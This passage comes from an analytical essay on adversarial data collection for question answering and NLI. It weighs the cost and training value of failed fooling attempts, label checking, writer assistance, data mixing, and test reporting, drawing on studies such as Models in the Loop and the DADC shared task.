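These prices don't measure how much a model learns. At a fooling rate of 27%, both teams get the same 270 successes, and the team that keeps everything also gets 730 failed attempts at no extra writing cost. If those failed attempts are trivial, training on all 1,000 examples may be hardly better than training on the successes alone.

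The same $190 would buy 1,270 standard questions, and models trained on standard data did better on most of that study's non-adversarial tests, even when the amounts of data were equal. The low price of failed attempts is therefore a good reason for a team to keep adversarial data it already has, but a weak reason to start collecting it.

Checking labels narrows the gap. Suppose the team checks every example it keeps and all of them pass.

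| Cost of checking one question | Per example, successes only | Per example, all attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.71 | $0.19 | 3.7 |
| 15 cents | $0.86 | $0.34 | 2.5 |
| 50 cents | $1.21 | $0.69 | 1.7 |
| $1.00 | $1.71 | $1.19 | 1.4 |

A team with money left over could check a failed attempt it already has for 15 cents, or buy and check another successful one for 86 cents. Checking the failure is better value if it improves the model at least 17% as much as the success would. If a check costs $1, that threshold rises to 59%. Nobody has directly measured how much a failure improves the model relative to a success, and the ratio probably depends on the test.

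The team could also check only the apparent successes and keep the failures without checking them. Suppose each check costs 15 cents and half the apparent successes are invalid, about the same share as in Adversarial NLI. The 135 valid successes would then cost $1.71 each if the team discarded its failures. If it kept them, each of the 865 examples would cost 27 cents.

### Which labels to check first

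The software that records a success only compares the model's answer with the one the question writer marked, so it will accept a question that makes no sense. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from before the shared task at the 2022 workshop on adversarial data collection. The team entered a garbled sentence about the revival of a computer game and marked "September 2004" as the answer. The model answered "the Tertiary Phase", and the screen displayed a message that the team had fooled the model.

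Other apparent successes are harder to judge. One of the team's published examples asks which nine composers Copland was excited to be close to in Paris. The reference answer includes Webern, Berg and Bartók, but in the passage they only "also impressed him", so a careful checker might reject that answer. Kaushik and colleagues told their writers not to ask about the structure of a passage, but a few did anyway. One asked for the number "one digit less" than the largest number in the passage. Checkers removed most such questions, but some remain in the final data.

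DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) set stricter rules. Each team submitted 100 questions and couldn't withdraw any. An expert then checked that each question had only one valid answer, that the answer was a stretch of the passage, and that finding it took no specialist knowledge. Writers could also flag a question if they thought it had fooled the model but the software hadn't detected it.

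In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) reviewed their own 100 questions before the official check. The software had recorded 47 successes and 53 failures. Only two of the successes were invalid, both because the team had highlighted the wrong answer, but ten of the failures had really fooled the model. A dataset limited to the recorded successes would have left out those ten, out of the team's 55 genuine successes.

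The main cause was the rule that counts an answer as correct if its F1 score is above 40%. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The reference answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. All four of the model's words appear in the seven-word reference answer, so F1 is about 73% and the attempt to fool the model counts as a failure. In another case, the model gave the wrong closing time for a walkway but matched enough of the other words to pass.

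These three writers had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing and judged their own work, so crowdworkers would probably produce more invalid successes, as they did in Adversarial NLI. The case for checking successes first is therefore strong, and the arithmetic of label noise also supports it.

After that, a question-answering team should probably check the failed attempts where the model's answer only partly matches the reference. An exact match is less likely to hide an error, because the writer and the model independently chose the same words. A small random sample of the remaining failed attempts would show whether they need more checking. This advice about failed attempts is an inference from one team's 100 questions, and tasks with fixed labels don't have partial matches.

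Ordinary examples need checking too. Wallace and colleagues discarded 30% of the standard hypotheses in the 20-round NLI experiment, so a fair comparison of costs should include verification for both standard and adversarial data.

### Does a higher fooling rate mean better training data?

A team might try to avoid the problem of failed attempts by helping writers succeed more often. In *Models in the Loop*, writers fooled the model much more often when a program suggested questions, and sometimes answers, to them. The table compares unassisted writers with two groups whose assistant was trained on the *Beat the AI* questions and suggested both questions and answers. All three groups were trying to fool ELECTRA. The scores are F1, and the last column gives the scores after adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set.

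| Help for writers | Seconds per question | Fooling rate | Minutes per verified success | Test: beat RoBERTa | MRQA | MRQA, SQuAD added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 | 60.1 |
| Most likely suggestions first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 | 30.7 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Suggestions ELECTRA did worst on first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 | 58.8 |

The assistants made successful attempts much easier to get, but models trained on the resulting data did better only on the adversarial test. Across all 16 groups with an opponent, fooling rate and F1 correlated at about +0.6 on questions that had fooled RoBERTa and −0.6 on the out-of-domain MRQA tests.

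The positive correlation probably comes more from differences between the assistants than from success at fooling the model. Three groups used an assistant trained only on SQuAD. Their fooling rates ranged from 2.3% to 4.7%, but the models trained on their questions all scored about 24 on the RoBERTa test. Six groups used an assistant trained only on *Beat the AI*, which is also the source of that test, and the models trained on their questions scored between 27.0 and 30.7.

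Five pairs of groups allow a cleaner comparison, because the groups in each pair differed only in the order of the suggestions. In every pair, starting with the suggestions that ELECTRA had done worst on, rather than the most likely ones, raised the fooling rate by at least two thirds and lowered the MRQA score by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The score on the RoBERTa test rose in three pairs and fell in two. Each group produced only one dataset, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to judge a writing tool by how often it helps people fool the model.

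Writers can also raise the fooling rate by skipping passages that look unpromising, as both Kovatchev and colleagues and Romero Diaz and colleagues did. Kovatchev and colleagues ranked first in the shared task before the official check, with a 62% model error rate. Skipping passages was sensible in a contest, but in a training set it would leave out the simple passages that make up much of ordinary text.

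### Mixing and weighting

Mixing in ordinary data is the best-supported way to protect performance on ordinary tests. Bartolo and colleagues found that models trained on unassisted adversarial questions scored slightly lower on SQuAD than models trained on standard questions. After they added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets, the adversarially trained models scored 0.4 points higher than the others. When Nie and colleagues replaced some ordinary NLI data with adversarial data, accuracy on ordinary tests barely changed.

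The best ratio of original to new data is unknown. *Models in the Loop* used equal amounts, while Kaushik and colleagues used about two original questions for each new one, with mixed effects on out-of-domain tests. It is also unclear whether a team starting without data should collect standard examples first. Small adversarial sets did worse than standard ones in the 20-round experiment but better in *Models in the Loop*.

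The evidence for weighting attempts by difficulty is even weaker. None of the comparisons of adversarial training sets tested giving more weight to successes or near misses. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on the order of suggestions, where focusing on difficult questions tended to lower out-of-domain scores. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable starting point.

If failures greatly outnumber successes, the team could also train a version with about two successes for every failure, roughly the mixture that beat success-only data in the randomised study. Nobody has compared this ratio with others, so it may not be the best. The team should choose between the versions using validation data that includes ordinary examples.

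Removing near-duplicates may be safer than removing easy examples. Wallace and colleagues used BLEU, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely each hypothesis resembled the most similar other one in its dataset. The average was 41.2 for standard data, 39.5 for data written against the updated model and 41.9 for data written against the fixed model. So people who face a fixed model may repeat themselves slightly more than people who face none, and their failed attempts could include many versions of the same idea.

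Whether or not a team trains on failed attempts, it should save every attempt along with the probabilities the model gave. Reweighting can't correct for selection if some examples had no chance of being kept, and a team that deletes its failed attempts can't decide to use them later.

### Report each kind of test separately

The best training set in *Models in the Loop* depends on the test. Among the 16 groups with an opponent, the highest SQuAD score came from a group with a SQuAD-trained assistant, the highest score on the RoBERTa test came from a group with an assistant trained on *Beat the AI*, and the highest MRQA score came from the group with no assistant. Averaging all the tests would hide these differences, and which group had the highest average would depend on how many tests of each kind the team had included.

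A report should therefore give separate scores for ordinary tests, adversarial tests and tests from other sources. For adversarial tests, it should also identify the model the writers were trying to fool and indicate whether failed attempts are included. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for their test sets, which let them check whether models had merely learned the habits of particular people. The difference in scores was small in their case, but the check takes little effort.

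Repeated training runs also matter, because success-only data gave very erratic results with BERT in the randomised study. For the shared task's training-data competition, DADC Workshop planned to train five models on each team's 10,000 examples and use the median score of the best three. This protects a team from bad luck but also hides how often training goes badly, so publishing all five scores would be more informative.

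### When might a team discard its failures?

Discarding failed attempts doesn't save money on writing, because the team has already paid for them. If the number of training examples is limited, keeping only verified successes makes sense mainly for a team whose tests also consist of successes. Other teams with room for only a few thousand examples should probably drop duplicates first.

The case for discarding failed attempts is stronger for a test set that is meant to be hard. If a model already answers 98% of the questions correctly, the test can show little further improvement. But Sam Bowman, in a keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*, argued that adversarial collection can make a test unrepresentative of the task and lower the rankings of systems similar to the current best ones.

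A team can reduce both problems by keeping a random sample of failures in the test set. Suppose 1,000 verified attempts include 270 successes and 730 failures. The team keeps all the successes and 73 of the failures, and counts each of those failures ten times when it estimates accuracy on all 1,000. It can still report the score on successes separately as the hard test. The other 657 failures can be used for training if they don't share passages with the test.

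The third case is a strong model for which the failed attempts are trivial. If the team plans to keep training that same model, dropping the easiest failed attempts should do little harm as long as the training data includes other ordinary examples. Near misses are still worth keeping. The argument for dropping easy attempts mostly fails if the data will train a new model, because the questions in *Models in the Loop* that were easy for a strong model still made good training data.

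Fooling a strong model is also expensive, and the questions that succeed are sometimes strange. When one person worked alone, Romero Diaz and colleagues needed about 26 minutes per success, which would cost $6.40 at the $15 an hour that Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time per success. One of the resulting questions is 29 words long and begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". The team thought many of its successful questions were too unnatural to have much practical use, and suggested using software to score questions for naturalness.

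Kovatchev and colleagues disagreed, arguing that unusual questions are fair targets because people can understand them and sometimes need to ask them. One of their examples is which venue hosted the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, on a date that falls between two moves described in the passage. Someone might well ask an assistant that. Both teams could be right about their own examples, but a team that keeps only questions that fool a strong model will collect both kinds and discard many plainer ones.
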